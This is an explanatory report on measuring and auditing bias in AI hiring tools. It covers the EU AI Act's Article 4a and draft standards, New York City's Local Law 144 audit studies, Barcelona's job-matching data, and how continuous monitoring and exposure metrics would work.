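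The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters planned to send the draft to the Commission by June 15, before opening it to public comment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026.

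According to DIN's summary, the draft's scope includes bias that the vendor and the employer do not want, judged by what they specified for the tool. But indirect discrimination doesn't depend on what anyone specified. For example, an employer could deliberately set its screener to reject applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The screener would do what the employer specified, but it may still discriminate unlawfully against women. If the final standard matches the summary's wording, a vendor could follow it and still sell a tool that produces unlawful results.

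CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May, doesn't set a threshold either. It requires vendors to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also includes steps for vendors to collect and review information after launch and decide what to do. A standard on logging reached the public comment stage on May 28, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

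By July, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the main standards for the act, which covers vendors' quality management, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité. An earlier version of that standard had failed its vote among national members and drawn 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier round of comment and voting went well. Comments from that round would then wait for the next edition, so the first bias standard could be published with known objections unresolved.

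The article *Standardised bias?* argues that the act leaves standards bodies to decide how to assess and reduce bias, and questions whether this is feasible or legitimate. The objection has some force, because the choice between equal pass rates and equal accuracy is partly political. But without a standard, each vendor would make that choice alone, with less public scrutiny.

### Article 4a: using sensitive data to look for bias

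Comparing results by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids organisations to process special-category data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so employers can compare results by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

The original AI Act contained an exception for bias detection, but only for vendors of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers, on the grounds that their actions can also cause bias. An employer's choice of cut-off is an example. The new article is already in force.

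Vendors and employers may use special-category data only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For employers, the bias must also be of a kind likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Both must meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

1. They cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
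2. They place technical limits on reuse of the data and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. They control and document access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. They do not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it in any other way.
5. They delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
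6. They record why they needed the data to detect and correct bias, and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition prevents an employer from sending the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnicity. It probably doesn't stop the employer from calculating the selection rates itself and sending only the totals, if the groups are too large for anyone to identify an individual. Whether an independent body could do the calculation for the employer and the vendor is disputed.

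The fifth condition fits a one-off investigation better than continuous monitoring. Suppose an employer finds that its screener is rejecting too many applicants from one ethnic group. Once it fixes the fault, it must delete the ethnicity data it used. To check that the fix has lasted, it needs ethnicity data from new applicants and a new reason why using that data is strictly necessary. It could keep anonymous monthly totals, but it couldn't later recalculate them for a different job or cut-off.

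The vendors' permission may not extend to monitoring a tool in live use. Paragraph 1 refers to the examination of training, validation and test data under Article 10, but doesn't mention post-market monitoring under Article 72. A vendor could argue that results from live use become test data once it uses them to check the model, but the wording doesn't settle the point. The employers' permission, in paragraph 2, isn't linked to Article 10.

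The standards may not help with this exception. Davenport, who leads the working group drafting the bias standard, listed the exception's original version as "not being standardised currently" in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

### Who has to measure the disparity?

Paragraph 2 of Article 4a ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Employers may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the paragraph doesn't require them to look for it.

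Suppose a vendor sells a screener to 50 employers, and one of them sets a cut-off that passes 20% of applicants from the ethnic majority and 12% of those from a minority, an impact ratio of 0.60. The vendor has a duty to monitor the tool, but its logs contain applicants' scores and not their ethnicity. The employer knows whom it interviewed and could ask applicants for their ethnicity, but it can't pass the individual answers on. Probably nobody will see the ratio unless the employer calculates it.

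On a narrow reading of the law, employers don't have to test their hiring tools for bias. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, suggests that Article 4a may give companies a clearer route to test for discriminatory outcomes in recruitment, but stresses that it creates no general obligation to do so. The history of the text supports this view. Lawmakers recognised that employers can cause bias and allowed them to check for it, but in the same paragraph expressly declined to add a duty to do so.

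The act can also be read more broadly. The sentence limits only the effect of that one paragraph, so it can't remove a duty found elsewhere, and Article 26 already requires employers to monitor the tool's operation. Discrimination is one of the main reasons the act treats hiring tools as high-risk, so monitoring them without looking at results by group would arguably defeat its purpose.

The narrow reading fits the wording better when the vendor's instructions don't cover group results, because Article 26 ties the employer's monitoring to those instructions. If the instructions include comparing selection rates by sex every three months and reporting the totals, Article 26 probably requires employers to do so. Vendors could close much of the gap by including such steps, at least for sex and age. They may hesitate, though, because customers might prefer a competitor whose instructions require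 less.

Enforcement has the same weakness. The 2026 amendments let national equality bodies obtain records kept under the act through the market authority, which must request them from the vendor or employer where necessary. But those records may not include selection rates by group if nobody had to calculate them.

The amended act adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. These guidelines could state whether monitoring a hiring tool's operation includes comparing results between groups.

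## How well do yearly audits work?

The longest record of yearly bias audits comes from New York City, the first place in the world to require them for commercial hiring software. Since July 5, 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has compared the tools' results by sex and race within the past year. Researchers and state officials have since studied how many employers comply and what their audits contain. A 2026 study of Barcelona's public employment agency covers five years of results from a system in use, and its author argues from them that periodic audits are not enough.

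### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there. The law also covers employment agencies in the city.

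The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then narrowed this definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a résumé screener's score half the weight in its decision and splits the rest between experience and a recruiter's rating, but an employer that uses the same screener and weights all three equally does not.

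For the law to apply, a computer must also determine at least some of the inputs and how much each one matters. A knock-out question that a recruiter writes therefore falls outside the law, however many applicants it rejects. So does searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion.

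Each employer decides whether its own tool meets the definition. It doesn't have to register the tool or explain its decision to anyone.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the separate ones. In the rule's example of a résumé screener, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group is below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Only seven of the 17 Native American women in the example passed, and one more pass would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

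For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, but few employers interview exactly the top half. In the earlier example, the same model gave women an impact ratio of 0.90 at one employer and 0.60 at another with a higher cut-off. The first employer's cut-off was close to the median, so an audit would report a ratio near 0.90 for both. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits.

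The law requires audits to cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not age, disability, pregnancy or other protected attributes. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 could therefore have an audit that showed no disparities. The civil liberties group NYCLU points out that the audits also don't check whether a tool works as advertised or assesses the abilities a job requires. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the outcome would depend on that question once an applicant had shown a gap between groups.

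Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still give its number of applicants and rate. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

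Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.40. Other discrimination laws still apply. An employer that fails to audit its tool can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day it uses the unaudited tool is a separate violation.

### Pooled records and test data

Auditors normally use records of real applicants, but these don't all have to come from the employer that posts the audit. A vendor can combine records from many customers, even if those customers hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the shared audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.

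Pooling data from several employers can hide a bad result. Suppose one employer supplies 5% of the pool and has an impact ratio for women of 0.50, while all the other employers pass men and women at the same rate. The audit that employer posts will show a ratio of about 0.98.

If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applications. The city hasn't defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data. It also forbids auditors to infer applicants' sex or race, for example from their names. An employer that never asks applicants for their race may therefore be audited on invented people instead of its real results, which gives employers a reason not to collect the data needed to measure real outcomes.

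### Few employers post an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits in autumn 2023 as a diligent job seeker might. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

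Researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have an audit that it hasn't posted. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law.

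The sample also leans towards employers of graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. Since the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers posted, about 2%, were below 0.80. The share is probably this low partly because employers with worse results chose not to publish them. They may have preferred to risk a fine, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year, because a discrimination suit that used a published ratio as evidence could cost far more. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began.

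Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in auditing for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in those interviews said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are recollections rather than counts, but they are consistent with the incentives.

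### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024. The researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

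Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80, while Wright and colleagues found that 2% of individual ratios were that low. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The reports in the earlier study, by Wright and colleagues, had about 30 ratios each, so a small number of low ones could affect many reports. The later study also covered more audits over a longer period. Its low ratios all involved race or combinations of race and sex, rather than sex alone. Those groups are often small, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

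**Missing group data.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this mattered, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. If a group had *n* known applicants, *s* of them were selected, and the group of *x* other applicants was unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

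Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 27 out of 150, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women who passed, the ratio would rise to 1.71.

On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 70% figure shows how little some of these audits establish, but it isn't evidence that the tools are biased.

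**Some audits used poor or unclear data.** Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores couldn't be used to judge the tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results. The city's rule allows audits to pool data from several employers, but readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit reflected the employer that posted it.

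**Missing or recycled years.** The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use records from the same period as the year before. An audit that reuses old records keeps to the yearly schedule but measures nothing new. Some employers or auditors also posted the new report at the same web address, overwriting the old one, and few reports gave a version number for the tool. Even when both years' results were available, it was hard to tell whether a change came from the software, the applicants or the choice of data.

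### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

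*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. Some companies may account for several instances, and some instances may not be violations, since employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law applies. Still, such a large difference suggests that the city's reviews were missing obvious cases.

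The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, which the local site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints from applicants can't easily fill that gap, because the city asks for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice will rarely know either. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote up their study, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

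The city has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144 and adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.) In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. That forecast covers all the department's work, including consumer protection, so it is only weak evidence about hiring tools.

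New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. But as of early December 2026, the council doesn't seem to have amended Local Law 144, so stricter enforcement would produce more audits of the same kind, with the same omissions.

### Five years of records from Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. When an employer sends in a vacancy, one of the agency's analysts turns it into filters and keywords and uses them to search a commercial platform called TalentClue. The analyst reads the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer, which interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

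*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from this process between September 2017 and September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The study compared results by sex, age and country of origin at several stages, then broke them down by salary, sector and contract type.

Taken as a whole, the results for men and women looked similar. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked different when the study divided them by type of job:

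| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also did worse than men of the same age, with a ratio of 0.77. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The study couldn't establish whether the agency had failed to reach them, its searches had excluded them, or someone had cut them from the dataset.

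The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that any single audit is "a snapshot of a moving target" and that organisations should monitor fairness continuously.

### How far to trust the Barcelona findings

Galdón-Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas, which audits algorithms. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with Local Law 144. The Barcelona paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from "independent evaluation providers", a service Eticas could sell. An EU research programme funded the work and nothing suggests that the figures are slanted, but the recommendations deserve more caution than the measurements.

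**The causes are unknown.** The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the study couldn't compare equally qualified men and women. It also couldn't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates, as the paper acknowledges. Candidates' preferences could still contribute to the full-time gap. The paper rules this out because analysts do the matching, but an analyst may be acting on a job seeker's wish for shorter hours. Women may also be matched more often to crowded fields where few candidates of either sex reach a shortlist.

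TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did so, which matters more than the ratios. If an analyst excluded women from a search for a warehouse job, that would be intentional discrimination, and a simple log of the filters would show it far more clearly than any statistic.

**Some of the paper's figures conflict.** It reports that 24% of the 497,000 entries, or about 119,000, lack a gender. But it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves at most 17,000 without one. It reports discard rates of 35% for men and 37% for women, but no higher than about 13% for any age group. The paper doesn't explain these differences. One possible reason is that some figures count people and others count entries.

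The finding of equal hiring is the least reliable, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. The "hired" figures therefore probably cover only some of the people employers hired. The shortlisting gaps are more reliable because they come from the agency's own decisions, and with this many entries, a difference as large as 9.00% against 11.87% is unlikely to be due to chance.

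The fall in the percentage-point gap between men and women overstates the improvement, because the overall shortlisting rate also halved over the period, from about 18% to about 9%. If 18% was the midpoint between the two groups' rates and men had the higher rate, about 21% of men and 15% of women were shortlisted in 2017, an impact ratio of 0.69. The same calculation for 2022 gives 0.87, which is a real improvement. But even if the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 percentage points. The 2017 figure also covers only September to December.

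### Would a Local Law 144 audit have passed Barcelona's system?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York's law would have looked at the hiring totals and concluded that the system did not discriminate. This argument is probably wrong, and the reasons affect what the study can show about yearly audits.

New York's law might not have required an audit. Barcelona's analysts search a database of registered job seekers, and the law exempts searches of a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific position. TalentClue's matching method is also secret, and if it only applies the filters and weights that analysts choose, the law doesn't cover it. Even if the method does more than that, the law wouldn't apply if the analysts gave its ranking no more weight than their own reading of the profiles.

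If the law did apply, the auditor would have used shortlisting rates rather than hiring totals. The rule defines the selection rate as the share of a group who move forward in the process, and its example is applicants whom the employer selects for an interview. In Barcelona that means the shortlist. Yearly audits of shortlisting would have shown a ratio of roughly 0.7 for women in 2017, well below the four-fifths threshold, and tracked the gap as it narrowed, with the ratio above the threshold by 2022.

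Auditing for racial bias would have been harder, because Barcelona Activa recorded candidates' country of origin but not their race or ethnicity, and New York City's rules don't allow auditors to guess it. New York might then have accepted an audit based on test data, but that would not have shown how the tool treated Barcelona's real candidates.

The paper is right that the required calculations would have missed most of its other findings. Local Law 144 doesn't require results by salary or contract type, so the ratios of 0.786 and 0.758 would not have appeared. It doesn't cover age, so the calculations would also have missed the result for women aged 46 to 55 and the absence of older candidates. But a yearly audit that divided the same records by salary, contract type and age would have found all of this. The study's best evidence is therefore for broader audits, and its evidence for more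 frequent ones is weak.

### What more frequent measurement would fix

Most of the failures in New York are problems of enforcement, not of how often anyone measures bias. An employer that wrongly treats itself as exempt, or pays for an audit and hides it, could do the same if the law required monthly monitoring. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. The city could then see which employers had filed nothing. Wright and colleagues would also define the law's coverage by the software's purpose, so that an employer couldn't avoid the law by describing its decision process differently.

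Measuring monthly instead of yearly would not fix problems of scope. Reports that covered only sex and race would still miss a tool's rejection of older applicants. Pooled records would still hide an employer with unusual results, and more frequent reports would not make random numbers informative.

The frequency of audits matters when something changes between them, as in the earlier example where a yearly total hid a vendor's October update. There is no documented case of this in New York or Barcelona. The New York reports are too few and too unclear to compare across years. Barcelona's trend is based on yearly figures, so a yearly audit would have produced the same series, and the study recorded no retraining or deliberate change that might explain the trend. The argument for continuous monitoring therefore rests mainly on the known ways software, settings and applicants change, and much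 less on observed cases where a yearly audit came too late.

A yearly audit also has an outsider do the calculation and gives the public a result to read, which an employer's own monitoring does not. Galdón-Clavell therefore proposes continuous monitoring in addition to independent audits. The monthly figures would show when a gap opened, and the auditor could check whether the employer had counted everyone and acted on the results.

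## What would continuous monitoring involve, and who would do each part?

Setting up continuous monitoring takes much longer than running the calculations. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial system at the Spanish job platform InfoJobs that processed about 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job ads in 46 minutes. A data scientist took about five months to build it, with help from colleagues. Most of that time went into joining data from different company databases, preparing the figures and designing the dashboard.

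The results were even harder to use. Staff in different roles had trouble interpreting them, and the company couldn't settle on legally appropriate thresholds, which limited the system's use for automatic alerts.

### Mapping the decisions

An employer has to start by listing every decision point in its hiring process, including who decides, what they see and what counts as passing. With a résumé screener, the decision points might be the knock-out questions, the score cut-off, the recruiter's choice of which files to open, the interview and the offer.

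Barcelona's employment agency had no such list until an auditor, Galdón-Clavell, drew one up, dividing the process into seven stages. Galdón-Clavell found no record of the search terms and filters that analysts used, the candidates each search left out, or the reasons for shortlisting anyone. The agency had no access to its vendor's matching logic, but it could have recorded the search terms, filters and reasons itself.

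### What to log

The log needs an entry for every application, including those that a knock-out question rejected within a second. An employer that keeps records only of the people who passed might see that 40% of them are women, but it can't tell whether the tool rejected women more often than men.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) recommends also recording which version of the tool made each decision, its settings at the time, the dates of vendor updates and any manual overrides. Without these records, an employer may see that results changed in March but have no way to find out why.

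| Record | Use | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Every application, with the job, the date and a code instead of a name | Calculating selection rates | Employer or vendor |
| Score, rank and what the recruiter saw | Measuring what the tool did | Vendor |
| Version of the tool and of any language model inside it | Linking a change in results to an update | Vendor and its suppliers |
| Knock-out questions, weights, filters, search terms and cut-offs | Separating the employer's choices from the model's | Employer |
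| Files opened and recommendations overridden | Separating recruiters' decisions from the tool's | Employer |
| Interviews, offers and hires | Measuring final outcomes | Employer |
| Sex, age and ethnicity, stored separately and linked by the code | Comparing groups | Employer or an independent body |

Recruiters at different employers can see the same score presented differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Some of its customers saw only whether it recommended an applicant, while others saw three colours or five tiers. A barely passing score could therefore appear as a recommendation to one recruiter and as a warning to another.

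### What to measure at each stage

**Who applies.** He and colleagues start with each group's share of applicants. In an InfoJobs dashboard example, women make up 39% of applicants for one job, compared with 43% across the platform and 35% for similar jobs. The comparison with similar jobs is more informative, and by that standard the ad did well. A sudden fall in the share could mean the ad's wording or delivery has changed, which selection rates wouldn't show.

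Continuous monitoring would measure selection rates, the share of each group that advances, at every step of hiring. For real estate and architecture vacancies in Barcelona, women made up 27.0% of the candidates whom searches returned but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. That drop is a reason to investigate how analysts reviewed the profiles, though it doesn't show whether their choices were justified.

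An employer should calculate these rates separately for each job. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This is the best available evidence that pooled figures like those New York accepts can hide disparities.

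Jobs with few applicants can also have little effect on an employer's own average. If one warehouse job draws 5,000 applicants and ten office jobs draw 50 each, the warehouse job largely determines the average. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two averages, one that weights jobs by their number of applicants and one that counts every job equally.

### Why a ranking needs a measure of exposure

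A selection rate counts everyone on a shortlist equally, but recruiters tend to read from the top. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that fairness measures designed for yes-or-no decisions therefore fit ranked lists poorly. The alternative is to measure exposure, or how much attention a candidate is likely to get from their position in the list.

He and colleagues give each position *R* a weight *w*(*R*) and define a group's exposure as its share of the total weight:

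exposure of group *g* = (sum of *w*(*R*) for members of *g*) / (sum of *w*(*R*) for all candidates)

One common weight is 1/log₂(*R* + 1), which gives 1 to first place, 0.5 to third and 0.29 to tenth.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the tool shortlists ten people, ranking five men first and five women after them. Both groups have a selection rate of 10%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the men's weights add up to 2.95 and the women's to 1.60. If recruiters ignore everyone below tenth place, women get 35% of the exposure, although they are half of the applicants.

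The women in this example might have scored only a point lower than the men. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) uses job seekers to illustrate how a small difference in estimated relevance can become a large difference in exposure. A monitor should therefore show the scores beside the ranks.

Exposure also captures how often people appear, since the same person in a candidate database may turn up in many searches or in none. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) compares the average exposure per member of each group. If 300 men receive 150 units of exposure over a month of searches and 300 women receive 90, the averages are 0.5 and 0.3.

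A simpler measure, called skew, subtracts a group's share of the pool from its share of the top places. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) suggests it for the ranked lists that recruitment agencies use. Skew is easier to explain to a manager, but it depends heavily on how many top places the employer counts. In the example above, the skew for women is zero for the top ten and minus 50 percentage points for the top five.

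One weakness of exposure is that someone has to choose the weights. If the recruiter opens all ten files with equal care, the order hardly matters and the 35% figure is misleading. The employer can estimate better weights from its log of which files recruiters opened. It should also average over many lists, because a single list is weak evidence. Even if men and women alternated down the list, with a man first, women would get only 45% of the exposure.

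### How often to check

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter, with extra ones after vendor updates, large changes in who applies, and changes to job requirements or cut-offs. They offer no evidence that a quarter is the right interval, and the number of applicants should matter more than the calendar. For an employer with several hundred applicants a month for one type of job, a reasonable schedule would be:

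- **Weekly:** check that the log is complete, and run a fixed set of test applications through the tool to see whether their scores have moved.
- **Monthly:** compare selection rates and exposure for the busiest jobs, both for that month and for the last three.
- **Quarterly:** do the same for smaller jobs over a longer period, and review who applies and who is hired.
- **Yearly:** have an independent auditor check the records and what the employer did about each alert.

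Some events justify an immediate extra check, including an update to the tool or its language model, a new cut-off or filter, use of the tool for a new type of job, a recruiting drive, a complaint, and a jump in the number of applicants whose demographic group is unknown. A hiring surge also justifies one, because an employer that receives ten times as many applications will often raise the cut-off to limit how many it has to read.

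The employer knows about some of these events in advance. Before it accepts an update, for example, it can have the vendor run last month's applications through the new version and compare the results. That would catch many faults before they affected anyone.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a logistics company uses a tool to screen applicants for customer service jobs. About 500 men and 400 women apply each month, and recruiters read the applications of everyone who scores at least 65 out of 100. In February, 150 men (30%) and 116 women (29%) passed. The vendor updated the tool on March 1, and nobody tested the new version first. In March, 150 men (30%) and 84 women (21%) passed, which is an impact ratio of 0.70.

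The company's rule is to investigate any ratio below 0.80 that is unlikely to be due to chance. On April 1 the system alerts the recruitment operations manager, whom the company has named in advance and authorised to stop using the tool.

The manager first checks the records. All 900 applications are in the log, and the share of applicants of unknown sex hasn't changed. The knock-out questions rejected almost nobody, so the gap comes from the scores. The cut-off is still 65, and the only relevant change in the log is the version number.

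The update is now the most likely cause of the gap, but March's applicants might differ from February's. The manager asks the vendor to rescore February's applicants with the new version, and it passes 150 men and 86 women. The applicants and their applications are the same, so the update must be responsible for most of the gap. The vendor then finds that the new version gives more weight to unbroken employment, and more of the women than the men have breaks in their work history.

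**Suspending the tool** would protect April's applicants at once. But recruiters would have to read 900 applications a month, and their judgement may be biased too. The vendor still has the February version, so the company goes back to that instead. If the vendor couldn't restore it, suspension would be the better choice. An employer in the EU may have to suspend the tool anyway once the AI Act's duties apply.

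**Changing a setting** wouldn't remove the cause of this problem, although it looks easier. Suppose that lowering the cut-off to 60 for everyone would pass 200 men and 140 women. The ratio would rise to 0.875 and the alert would stop. But the tool would still mark down people with employment gaps, so many women would appear near the bottom of a longer list and the exposure figures would remain poor. A new cut-off makes sense when the old one caused the problem, which it didn't here. Lowering it only for women would be unlawful in the United States.

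**Re-examining rejected applicants** is the only one of the three that helps people whom the tool turned down in March. The vendor uses the restored version to rescore all of March's applicants, both men and women. It passes 44 people whom the update had rejected, 34 women and 10 men. Recruiters read their applications and contact those who applied for jobs that are still open. Nobody who had already passed loses their place. Now 32% of the men and 29.5% of the women have passed, so the women's pass rate is 0.92 times the men's.

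This remedy has to come quickly, before vacancies are filled, and the vendor must have kept its old models and data. Bommasani and colleagues showed that it can be done on a large scale. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models and got results for 939. The other 61 had no results because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

The manager records the alert, the checks, the cause, the decision, who approved it and how many people the company reconsidered. The manager also records that the company rejected the update because the job doesn't require unbroken employment. Under US law, that is a safer reason than wanting more women to pass. April's ratio is 0.95, which suggests the fix worked. When the vendor offers a corrected version in June, the company tests it on February's and March's applicants before accepting it.

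Much of this went smoothly because the company had prepared. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers decide beforehand what would make them suspend a tool, who can order the suspension, whom to contact at the vendor and how recruiters would screen applicants in the meantime.

### Who knows what

The logistics company also had a cooperative vendor. Without one, an employer usually can't find out what changed inside the model, and the vendor may never learn that the results differ by sex.

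Sharma and Molamohammadi's study is the most detailed account of this problem, but it contains no new data. It reviews published research and analyzes the EU AI Act, New York's Local Law 144 and Colorado's 2024 act, which legislators have since replaced. It can therefore show how split responsibility could lead to discrimination, but not how often it does. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe their recommendations as starting points that still need testing.

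One of their main points is that parts which seem fair separately can discriminate together. For example, a résumé parser from one company might fail to read dates when a work history has a gap. A ranking model from another company might then treat the missing dates as missing experience. The ranking model would look fair in a test with complete data, and a general test of the parser might show only a few blanks that seem harmless.

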